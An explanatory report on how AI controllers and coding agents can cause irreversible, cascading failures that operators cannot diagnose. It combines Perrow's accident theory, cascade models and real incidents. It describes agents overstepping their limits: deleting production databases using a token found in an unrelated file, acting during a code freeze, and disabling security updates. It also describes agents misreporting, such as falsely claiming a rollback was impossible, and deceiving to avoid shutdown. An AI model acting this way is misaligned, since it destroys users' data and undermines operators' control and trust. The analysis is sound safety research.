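# Irreversible and cascading failures when an AI changes systems its operators cannot diagnose

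## The risk and its parts

Companies and public bodies have begun to let AI systems act as well as advise, in tasks such as reconfiguring a computer network, editing a database or shifting load around a power grid. An AI could make a wrong change whose effects spread to parts of the system that nobody meant to touch, and the damage could become permanent before the operators work out what happened. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and the original mistake can be small.

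The managed system is whatever the AI changes, such as a network, a database, a plant or a market. The controller is whatever decides on the changes and makes them, and an AI controller is one whose decisions come from a trained model. The operators are the people responsible for the managed system and its controller.

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers AI agents, which are software that uses a language model to plan and act with little human involvement. The agencies wrote that such agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, and advised organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advised organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and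 to plan for it, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*). The guidance shows what security agencies worry about, but it illustrates the risks with hypothetical scenarios, so it is poor evidence of how often these things happen.

An error becomes the kind of failure described above only if it spreads, nobody can undo it in time, and the operators cannot tell what caused it.

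### An invented example: a town's water network

A hypothetical town of 40,000 people gets its water from one treatment works. Pumps push the water through a network of pipes to an eastern and a western district, each with its own storage tank, and remotely operated valves control the flow. Chlorine goes in at five points to kill bacteria. Every five minutes, an AI controller, which is a neural network, reads 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters, then sets the pumps, valves and chlorine doses. A crew of two watches the screens.

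The town is invented, but parts of it come from research. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, trained neural networks to dose chlorine in a simulated network with the same number of dosing points and sensors as the town, and the same five-minute step. The researchers worked only in simulation because a live water supply is too important to experiment on. Their neural networks controlled only the chlorine, while the AI in the invented town also controls pumps and valves.

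At one in the morning the controller closes a valve between the two districts and slows the eastern pumps, which saves electricity. That same night a little sewage seeps into the eastern pipes through a cracked main. Normally this would do no harm, because the chlorine would kill the bacteria.

The valve change affects the whole town because the water's flow and quality depend on each other, a relationship Monsia and colleagues describe as tightly coupled. Chlorine travels with the water and decays on the way. With the pumps slowed, water sits longer in the eastern tank and reaches the far taps with too little chlorine. The controller responds to the low readings by raising the dose upstream of both districts, so the western district, whose water is fresh, gets too much.

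The crew can reopen the valve in a minute, but it cannot recall water that people have already drunk. It has only the few hours before anyone drinks the contaminated water to act. This is the recovery window, the time between a harmful change and the moment its damage becomes permanent.

By ten o'clock the crew can see that chlorine is low in the east and high in the west. A broken sensor, a blocked dosing pump, a burst main, contamination or something the controller did could each explain part of that. If the crew suspects the controller, it has to search nine hours of decisions, which is 108 rounds of settings at one every five minutes. The log lists the settings but not the reasons for them, and closing a valve at night looks sensible. The sewage doesn't appear on the screen either. In Monsia and colleagues' simulations, the controller also had no direct way to sense contamination and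 had to cope using its usual readings.

### Why any two conditions are usually survivable

If the valve had served a single street, a few people might still have fallen ill and the cause might still be a mystery, but the harm would have stayed on that street. The crew could have shut off its water, sent a water truck and taken their time investigating. A failure that doesn't spread is disastrous only when the part it hits holds everything of value, such as the only copy of a database.

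Suppose water pressure drops across the town and nobody knows why, but the change can be reversed. The crew puts every pump and valve back to yesterday's position, the pressure returns, and the explanation can wait. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make the same point in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, noting that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. But the crew needs a rough idea of how far back to go, and the problem may return the next night if its cause is still unexplained.

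Knowing the cause is the weakest protection of the three. If the crew learns at two in the morning that the valve is to blame, it can reopen the valve, drain the eastern tank and tell residents to boil their water before anyone drinks it. If it learns this at noon, knowing helps much less. A dam failure is easy to understand but often impossible to stop, so warning time matters. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), 3,000 people died when the Vaiont dam in Italy failed without warning, but only a few died at the Grand Teton dam in the United States, where there were a few hours of warning.

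The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that article, reasoned in a similar way about chemical disasters. A mass poisoning needs a large release, the wrong wind, a population nearby with no warning, and a poor emergency response. If any one of these is missing, the accident may not become a catastrophe. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential. None met the rest of the conditions.

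Chemical plants often avoid harm by luck, because the wind does not depend on how many people live downwind. That luck is less likely with an AI controller, because the conditions for harm may well occur together. A controller that acts every five minutes across a whole town is useful because it is fast and handles more than a person can follow. Those same qualities help an error spread, shorten the time for undoing it and make its cause harder to find.

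### Coupling, complexity and normal accidents

Perrow's theory explains why the first and third conditions so often occur in the same places. Perrow recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that he was asked in 1979 for a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That work grew into his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory rests on two properties of a system.

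Coupling is how much and how quickly a change in one part alters other parts. The essay *When Accidents Are Normal* reproduces the book's definition of tight coupling, "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must happen in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. A loosely coupled system leaves room to pause, reorder steps or improvise.

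Interactive complexity concerns how parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of operation, whether or not a designer meant them to. Perrow's signs of it include parts that sit close together, connections that serve several functions at once, feedback loops, controls that interfere with each other, and indirect readings of the system's state. He called the opposite kind of system linear, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, failures in the two stages can interact unexpectedly.

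Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so its failures are fast but understandable. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so surprising things happen all the time, but the dean can delay or retract a bad decision. The kind of accident Perrow described requires both, and he classified nuclear plants as having both.

He argues that every part of a system can fail, including its designs, equipment, procedures, supplies and operators. People add safeguards, which deal well with the failures they foresaw. Sooner or later, though, in his account, two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures cascade, with each failed part causing others to fail before anyone can step in.

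Testing cannot remove the problem because failures can combine in too many ways. A plant with 100 parts has 100 single failures to examine, but 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. In a linear system, almost all of those combinations are harmless because the parts do not interact. In a complex system, an unknown share of them are harmful, and safeguards add more parts and therefore more combinations.

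Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency injection of water, which made matters worse. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow concluded that the accident came from the way the parts fitted together, since replacing any single part or person would have left the same kind of accident possible. He called such an accident "normal" because it arises from the system itself, even if it is very rare.

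Perrow applied the label "normal accident" sparingly. He held that single-component failures are preventable and far more common than system accidents, and he excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima because managers there had not tried hard to be safe. Whether normal accidents are inevitable is disputed, and Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic. They also correct him by noting that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, if the components interact badly.

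The water network fits the theory fairly well. The cracked main was harmless with normal chlorine, and the closed valve was harmless with clean pipes. An inspector who checked the valve, the pumps and the controller one by one might pass all of them.

An AI controller affects both of Perrow's properties. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, so normal accidents should increase. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Maas argued in 2018 that even narrow AI systems are prone to such accidents, partly because they are complex and opaque and interact quickly. These are arguments by analogy, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) reasonably warns that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment has to show which interactions would cause the damage.

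The guidance on AI agents describes a hypothetical case that meets this demand. Several agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks for one another. A small flaw in how they hand over work makes them replan repeatedly, until the extra traffic strains the system. Some parts then fail, agents fill the gaps with invented outputs, and other agents accept those outputs as true. The guidance attributes the cascade to the system's interconnected structure and the agents' autonomy rather than to any single bug, which is very close to Perrow's claim.

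Perrow also identified a dilemma that helps explain why AI control appeals to people. Tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because only the top of an organisation sees the whole system and there is no time to confer. But if the system is also complex, decisions need to be local, because only the people close to a small failure can make sense of it. He saw no clear way to have both. An AI controller seems to offer one, since it can read every sensor at once and respond immediately. But the operators then no longer have the overall view themselves, and they have to rebuild it quickly when the controller is wrong.

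### Detection, diagnosis and opaque controllers

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, while diagnosis means finding which change or fault caused it and by what path. The crew at Three Mile Island knew it had an emergency but did not know the cause. According to Perrow, the insight that saved the rest of the core came from someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

Detection alone lets operators stop the controller, close off a district or go back to earlier settings. They need a diagnosis to repair the right thing, judge which earlier state was healthy, and be confident that the fault will not return. In the invented town, the crew detects the problem at ten in the morning, but diagnosing it could take weeks.

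Diagnosis is harder when the controller is opaque, meaning that operators cannot reliably read or reconstruct its reasons for a decision. A complicated controller is not necessarily opaque. A pump scheduler might contain thousands of rules that engineers wrote over twenty years, but a patient engineer could still feed it last night's readings, see which rules applied, and conclude that it closed the valve because the tank was more than half full and electricity was expensive. The same engineer can replay a neural network's calculation and see every number in it without finding a reason for the decision.

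Agents built on language models can be harder to diagnose, because replaying a decision may not reproduce it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that the same prompt can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text, or changes in the environment. Agents may also start other agents that the operators never see, and their logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful part is hard to find.

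The line between complicated and opaque controllers is somewhat blurry. Thousands of rules are effectively opaque to a tired crew with only an hour to spare, and research on interpreting neural networks may recover some of the reasons for their decisions. Operators can also fail to understand the system being controlled. The crew at Three Mile Island was confused without any AI involved, because the plant's condition was hard to determine. Adding an AI controller to a complex system gives operators a second thing they may not understand.

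### Accident and sabotage

This risk can arise without a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and might damage a water network on purpose. The controller in the example was working to save electricity, as its designers intended, and had no information about the crack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that organisations can also produce dangerous results without a malicious person or a misaligned AI, when decisions that each look reasonable combine badly. In the town, the supplier might have tuned the controller to cut energy bills, a manager might have trimmed the night shift because the controller worked so well, and each might have assumed that the other was watching the chlorine.

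Some cases fall between accident and sabotage. The agencies' guidance describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. The agent is not aiming to cause harm, but it is pursuing something its designers did not want.

The two risks overlap most in diagnosis, because a mistake and a deliberate act can look identical from outside. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis, describes an agent that flags conversations as its operators expect but chooses each action to serve its own goals. Operators who cannot reconstruct why a valve closed cannot rule out sabotage. A hostile system would also benefit from the tight coupling and short recovery window that make mistakes dangerous.

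The remedies for honest and deceptive controllers overlap less. Restoring yesterday's settings works in both cases, but monitoring is less dependable with a deceptive controller, which might try to defeat it. The guidance reports that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown or conceal weaknesses it has found. After the valve incident, the crew has to decide whether to leave the controller running, quite possibly before they know whether it is deceptive.

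## Why an AI system makes changes it does not understand

The controller in the fictional town put people at risk even though it did what its designers wanted. Real AI systems have made similar mistakes, and the best-documented ones come from software, where companies already let agents change live systems.

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a harness. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the task ends. The model therefore works only from the text it receives and what it learned in training. If neither includes an important fact, such as where a company keeps the only copy of its customer records, a command that looks sensible can do a lot of damage.

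### A partial view of the system

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. Car rental firms use its software for reservations, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

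According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system kept separate from production, the live version that customers use. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single deletion request, which took nine seconds. The volume held the production data and its backups.

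The people involved did not fully understand the system either. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. He also complained that Railway had buried in its documentation the fact that wiping a volume wipes its backups.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway confirmed the recovery by email to the publisher of Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

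The recovery depended on the kind of deletion. Railway keeps off-site backups for hardware failures and disasters, and it could use a snapshot because the agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's system. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same recovery and was told that the two scenarios were very different.

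*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the deletion, the token found on disk and the recovery. The nine-second figure and the details of the task come only from Crane. The evidence for the agent's reasons is weaker still, because the model generated this explanation when Crane asked for one, and Futurism rightly cautioned that this makes the account not wholly reliable. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

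The model, the permissions and the infrastructure all contributed. The model was at fault for proposing a deletion, because nobody had asked for one and Crane had given the agent written rules against destructive actions. The token had access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious, while Crane maintained that every token had full power. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API. Railway would have refused the request if the token had been narrower, and Crane could have undone the deletion if the delay had applied, so most of the harm seems to have come from the permissions and infrastructure.

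Agents also lose track of files they are working on directly. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counted 134 destructive operations and 105 failures to retrieve relevant context among coding assistants' failures, and traces both to agents acting on stale or incomplete information about a project. It proposes making agents read a file before writing to it.

### A wrong guess about scope

The scope of a change is what it should touch and how far it should go. In the text it produced for Crane, the PocketOS agent attributed its action to a wrong guess about scope, saying it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. A controlled experiment found the same pattern without relying on a model's explanation of its own behavior.

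*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each job was written in 32 ways, giving 2,208 prompts. The versions differed only in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or production system. The agents ran without human approval, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

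The agents' accuracy depended most on whether the prompt clearly identified the target. When the prompt identified one object unambiguously, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted did the right thing and nothing more. When the wording fitted several objects, only 8.6% did, and 75.1% changed the wrong object. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agents could use the tools well, but picked a plausible object from the context instead of asking which one the user meant.

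Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question in 38% to 45% of its runs, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7%. The rate also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex harness but in 10.5% inside another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes it easier for the model to ask the user a question.

An agent can also go too far when the request looks simple. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who casually asks for a folder to be tidied. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking backup that is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products shown deleted the backup. They would still have passed a test that checked only whether the junk files were gone.

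### Repair of a symptom

The PocketOS agent was trying to clear an error. Deleting and recreating a component often does this, and it is a good fix when the component can be rebuilt from saved instructions. If the component holds the only copy of some data, that data is lost, and the error message does not show which case applies. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer posting as johanstivenrengifo reported that an agent asked to analyse a connection error deleted the database and its disk, then set up an empty replacement. Nobody has verified that report.

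A more prominent case involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rafe Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to one customer system in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told him about the interruption and said the tool had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS did not then require a second person to review such changes. The Stack repeated a senior employee's description of the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

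Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a spending tracker, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". However, Amazon did add safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

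Both sides agree that an interruption in December affected one service. Only the newspaper's anonymous sources describe Kiro's plan to delete and recreate the environment, and Amazon did not address it in its rebuttal. The two explanations are compatible because excessive permissions explain why the change could go through, but not why anyone or anything would choose to delete the environment. If the sources are right, the tool made a poor choice and Amazon's access settings let it take effect. Without Amazon's internal review, outsiders cannot divide the blame more precisely.

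### Conditions unlike the training data

A trained model learns its behaviour from examples, and it may behave badly in situations unlike those examples. If the supplier in the invented town had trained its controller only on simulated pipes without cracks, that training would not have prepared the controller for a night when stale water was dangerous.

This route is the hardest to demonstrate in a real incident, because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training data contained. The nearest candidate is a July 2025 incident involving Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. When Lemkin questioned the agent, its replies attributed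 the deletion to panic after database queries came back empty. An empty result where data should be is unusual, but an explanation like this from a model is poor evidence of what caused its output.

Qu and colleagues offer better evidence, though it concerns the gap between testing and use more than the gap between training and use. They gave agents 76 scenarios, each with and without a passage stating what the user had authorised. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removing the passage raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Real users seldom write such a passage, so a developer who tests only with careful instructions will underestimate how often out-of-scope actions occur. For GLM-4.6, the effect was 2.6 percentage points instead of 17.1 when the researchers also varied several other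 features of the scenarios.

### Failure to recognise that an action is permanent

After the deletion, Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database had been destroyed, according to his posts reproduced in LatestLY (2025). He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack (2025), listed database changes among the things a rollback covers. Analytics India Magazine nevertheless reported as fact that the operation could not be reversed.

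An operator who believed the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered might have given up on data that was still there, or overwritten it while starting again. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. He announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The model was at fault for acting during the freeze and for making the false claim about recovery. But Replit had built a product in which an agent doing development work could reach the live database, and the announced fixes suggest that no technical control enforced the freeze.

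At PocketOS the agent made the opposite error, treating a deletion as an ordinary repair. Railway's documentation described the deletion as permanent. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee quoted that line to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and explained that the 48-hour grace period applied only to deletions made through the website. Whether the same action could be reversed therefore depended on how it was requested, which is why Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, argue for declaring in advance how reversible each tool's actions are.

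Ji and colleagues tested whether agents hold back when the stakes are higher. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would spread to others and nobody could undo it. The two conditions differed only in the prompt's wording, so the contrast may have been too weak to affect the agents. Still, the difference was small for all five combinations of model and harness. Agents may act this way partly because of what developers measure. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, reports that the benchmarks it covers count an irreversible payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if the information behind the action later proves out of date.

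### How often agents make harmful or out-of-scope changes

The incidents are not enough to answer this, because none of the accounts includes how often the same tools ran safely. Publicity is also uneven, since a company that loses data without the public noticing has little reason to announce it. PocketOS became widely known because its founder wrote a long, angry post, and the Kiro story because employees talked to a newspaper.

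Deciding which incidents count is difficult. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before the meeting they were prepared for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. Reports can also overstate the damage. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a post on Railway's forum, danniel-porto (2026) described losing a whole database. An automated reply pointed out that the user's own screenshots showed the deletion as discarded, so it had never taken effect.

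Benchmarks at least record the total number of runs, but the reported rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. In Ji and colleagues' test, agents touched the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Excluding runs in which the agent did nothing raises the range to 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract gives only the higher range and doesn't mention the exclusion. There is a case for either range. *SABER* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, leaves refusals and failures out of its main rate so that a model cannot improve its score by doing nothing.

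These rates also come from deliberately difficult prompts. Only one of Ji and colleagues' 32 wordings was fully explicit, so a company whose staff write clear requests should see fewer errors. The models were mostly small and cheap, and the agents worked in sealed test environments where they could not check with a colleague. Ji and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a forecast of incidents in settings where humans approve actions.

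Qu and colleagues found a lower rate. Over about 7,500 runs in 500 scenarios, agents took out-of-scope actions 10.8% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code running without its permission checks. This roughly 25-fold difference suggests that a model's rate doesn't mean very much without knowing the harness. A person re-examined 50 of the runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic check were false alarms, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

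Agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) completed over 95.1% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% of runs both succeeded and avoided causing harm. The benchmark was built to elicit this failure, so it shows how much a task-completion score can miss but not how often harm occurs in daily use. Out-of-scope actions also don't always do damage. Deleting a stray temporary file, for example, would often be harmless, but *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) deliberately counts violations of a task's boundaries whether or not they are unsafe.

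Ji and colleagues also found that the risk depends heavily on what the agent is changing. On jobs involving a self-contained object, such as a file, a ticket or a stored package, agents exceeded their scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the type of job. The figure was 59.8% for deployments and network traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure settings such as capacity and alerts, though the researchers treat the last figure as a trend because it comes from few tasks. They attribute the higher rates to the shared mechanisms these jobs go through. An agent that edits a routing rule to fix one service changes the traffic of every other service that uses the rule.

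## How a small change spreads through a coupled system

After an agent edits a shared routing rule, the services that use the rule may overload services that don't. Researchers who study power grids and other networks have built simple models of how far a failure like this spreads. Each of the three models below isolates a different reason why a small change can cause a large failure.

### Branching

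Suppose each failed part causes, on average, r further parts to fail. One failure leads to r failures in the next round, r² in the round after that, and so on. If r is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the total, including the original failure, is 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

Suppose each failure directly causes r further failures on average. With r at 0.5, one failure leads to an average total of 2, counting the first. At 0.9 the average total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. If r is above 1, the calculated total has no limit, and some cascades grow until they have spread through much of the system.

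The total rises very steeply as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.50 to 0.59 takes the total from 2 to about 2.4, while the same increase from 0.90 to 0.99 takes it from 10 to 100. The value of r also depends on the state of the whole system, so an unchanged pump that could absorb a neighbour's failure on a quiet night might not manage it during a heatwave.

### Why small failures say little about the largest

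Cascades vary widely in size, which an average does not show. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) treats a blackout as a branching process and describes the case r = 1, where the share of cascades larger than a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size. Cascades above a threshold a hundred times larger are therefore only ten times rarer. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large cascades are uncommon but not negligible.

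At r = 1, a cascade is about as likely to grow as to shrink in each round. Most start with one failed part and soon die out by chance. The few that survive the early rounds have many failed parts at once, and these are unlikely to all stop causing further failures until many more rounds have passed.

If r is a little below 1, the tail is heavy up to a point and then drops off. That point grows with the square of 1/(1 − r), so it moves out very fast as r approaches 1. The table gives figures calculated for a very large system in which the number of further failures each failure causes has mean r and follows a Poisson distribution, which Kornbluth and colleagues also used.

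| r | Average size of a cascade | Share with ten parts or fewer | Share with more than 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99% | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 83% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 76% | about 1 in 60 |

Most cascades look alike in the bottom two rows, but a cascade of more than 1,000 parts is well over a thousand times more likely in the last row. Someone who watched 40 cascades at r = 0.99 would have about an even chance of seeing none that large, so not having seen a large cascade is weak evidence that the system is safe.

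Engineers can do better by estimating r directly, counting how many further failures each failure caused. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) takes this kind of approach with outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs power lines in the north-western United States. It argues that modelling cascades approximately is better than leaving them out. But such an estimate describes the system as it was when the failures happened. If a controller changes the settings every five minutes, last year's r may no longer apply.

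### Load redistribution and spare capacity

A branching model starts from a given r, but an example with pumps shows where r comes from. Five pumps share a load evenly, each moving 100 litres a second and able to move up to 120. If one stops, each of the other four has to move 125, so all four overload and stop too. If each pump could move up to 130, the other four would keep running.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), extended this idea to large networks. They defined a part's normal load as the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and gave each part a capacity of (1 + a) times that load, so that a = 0.2 means 20% spare. They then removed one part, recalculated the routes, and removed every part whose load now exceeded its capacity, repeating the last two steps until nothing else failed.

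In simulated networks of about 5,000 parts, where a few parts had many links and most had few, the damage depended heavily on which part was removed first. With 20% spare capacity, removing a single one of the most heavily loaded parts shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with 100% spare capacity, the same removal shrank the main connected cluster by more than a fifth. Removing a part at random seldom did much, because most parts carried little load. In networks where every part had three links, removing one caused no cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

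An AI's wrong changes are probably closer to the first case than to random breakdowns, since Ji and colleagues' agents exceeded their scope most often on shared infrastructure. The damage may also appear far from the change. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used the same kind of model with 50% spare capacity and found that the overloaded links could be far from the failed link, so operators who check only near a change could miss them. A review, *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), notes that mathematicians still lack a full account of this long-distance spread.

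The pumps also show how an AI controller could raise r without anything appearing to be wrong. Suppose each of the five pumps can move up to 150. If one fails, the other four can move 125 each, so no others fail. Now suppose a controller whose job is to save electricity turns one pump off because four can do the work with less power. The four run at 125, every reading is within its limit, and the town gets its water. But if one of those four fails, the other three would have to move 167 each, and all three would stop too unless the idle pump started in time.

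Kornbluth and colleagues conjecture that electricity companies keep r low enough to avoid enormous blackouts, but only just below 1 because spare capacity costs money. An AI controller that optimises for cost could reach the same point much faster, and across every margin it can adjust.

Making the controller keep a reserve can make cascades much rarer without preventing large ones. Power companies already have such a rule, called N−1, under which a grid must keep working after the loss of any single line. Kornbluth and colleagues simulated grids built to this standard and removed two random lines at a time. Only about 3% of the trials overloaded any further line, but in most of the simulated grids, the few cascades that did start could still become very large. A company that adopted the rule would see far fewer small failures and might wrongly conclude that large ones could no longer happen.

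An AI controller could also lower r, since it could check many more combinations of failures than a human planner and keep spare capacity where it matters most. This depends on what its designers ask it to optimise. The risk that r rises is an inference from how these models work, and none of these studies measured it in a live system run by an AI.

### Networks that need each other

A power station may need a computer network to control it, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each part depends on one partner in the other. A part works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main working cluster of its own network.

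The researchers destroyed a randomly chosen share of the parts in one network, which also disabled their partners in the other network. Parts that had lost their connection to the main cluster then stopped working, and so did their partners. This broke up the second network, which disabled more parts in the first, and the process continued until no more parts failed.

For networks with random links, the share of parts still working at the end, S, can be calculated from the average number of links per part, k, and the share of parts that survive the initial damage, p. For a single network, S = p(1 − e^(−kS)), where the term in brackets is the chance that a part has at least one link to the working cluster. When two networks need each other, a part and its partner must both have such a link, so the term is squared and S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

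The collapse is abrupt because a part needs a link to the working cluster in both networks, which squares its chance of working. Suppose each part has four links in each network and only 1% of the parts are still working. In a single network, a part that survived the initial damage has about a 4% chance of a link to this small cluster. The cluster can therefore sustain itself if at least a quarter of the parts survived, because a quarter of 4% is 1%. With two networks, the chance is 4% of 4%, or 0.16%, which is too small to sustain a 1% cluster even without initial damage. The pair therefore either keeps a large working cluster or loses everything.

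Buldyrev and colleagues calculated the share of parts that must survive random initial damage for a working core to remain. This threshold is 2.4554/k for the pair and 1/k for a single network, where k is the average number of links per part. With four links per part, it is 61.4% for the pair and 25% for a single network. If 62% of the parts survive the initial damage, about 37% of the pair's parts still work at the end. If 61% survive, none do, although a single network with the same damage would keep about 54% working.

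Near the threshold, the cascade takes many rounds to finish. Just beyond it, the losses in the middle rounds are small, so a network that will collapse completely could look as if it is stabilising. Having a few parts with very many links helps a single network survive random damage but makes the coupled pair more fragile, because a well-connected part in one network may depend on a poorly connected part in the other.

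An AI controller can create a dependence of this kind. If the invented town's controller ran in a distant data centre, the pumps would need the computers and the communication lines, and some of those might need electricity from the same grid as the pumps. Local manual control would break the circle if the crew still knew how to use it.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. No AI was in charge. People in control rooms made the switching decisions, and conventional protection devices disconnected the power plants. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published a briefing from the 49-member expert panel that investigated. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and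 Portugal* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind because excessive voltage drove it.

The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it pushes the voltage up, and equipment that absorbs it brings the voltage down. When long power lines carry little load, they produce more reactive power than they use. If the voltage at a power plant gets too high, a protection device disconnects the plant, which engineers call a trip.

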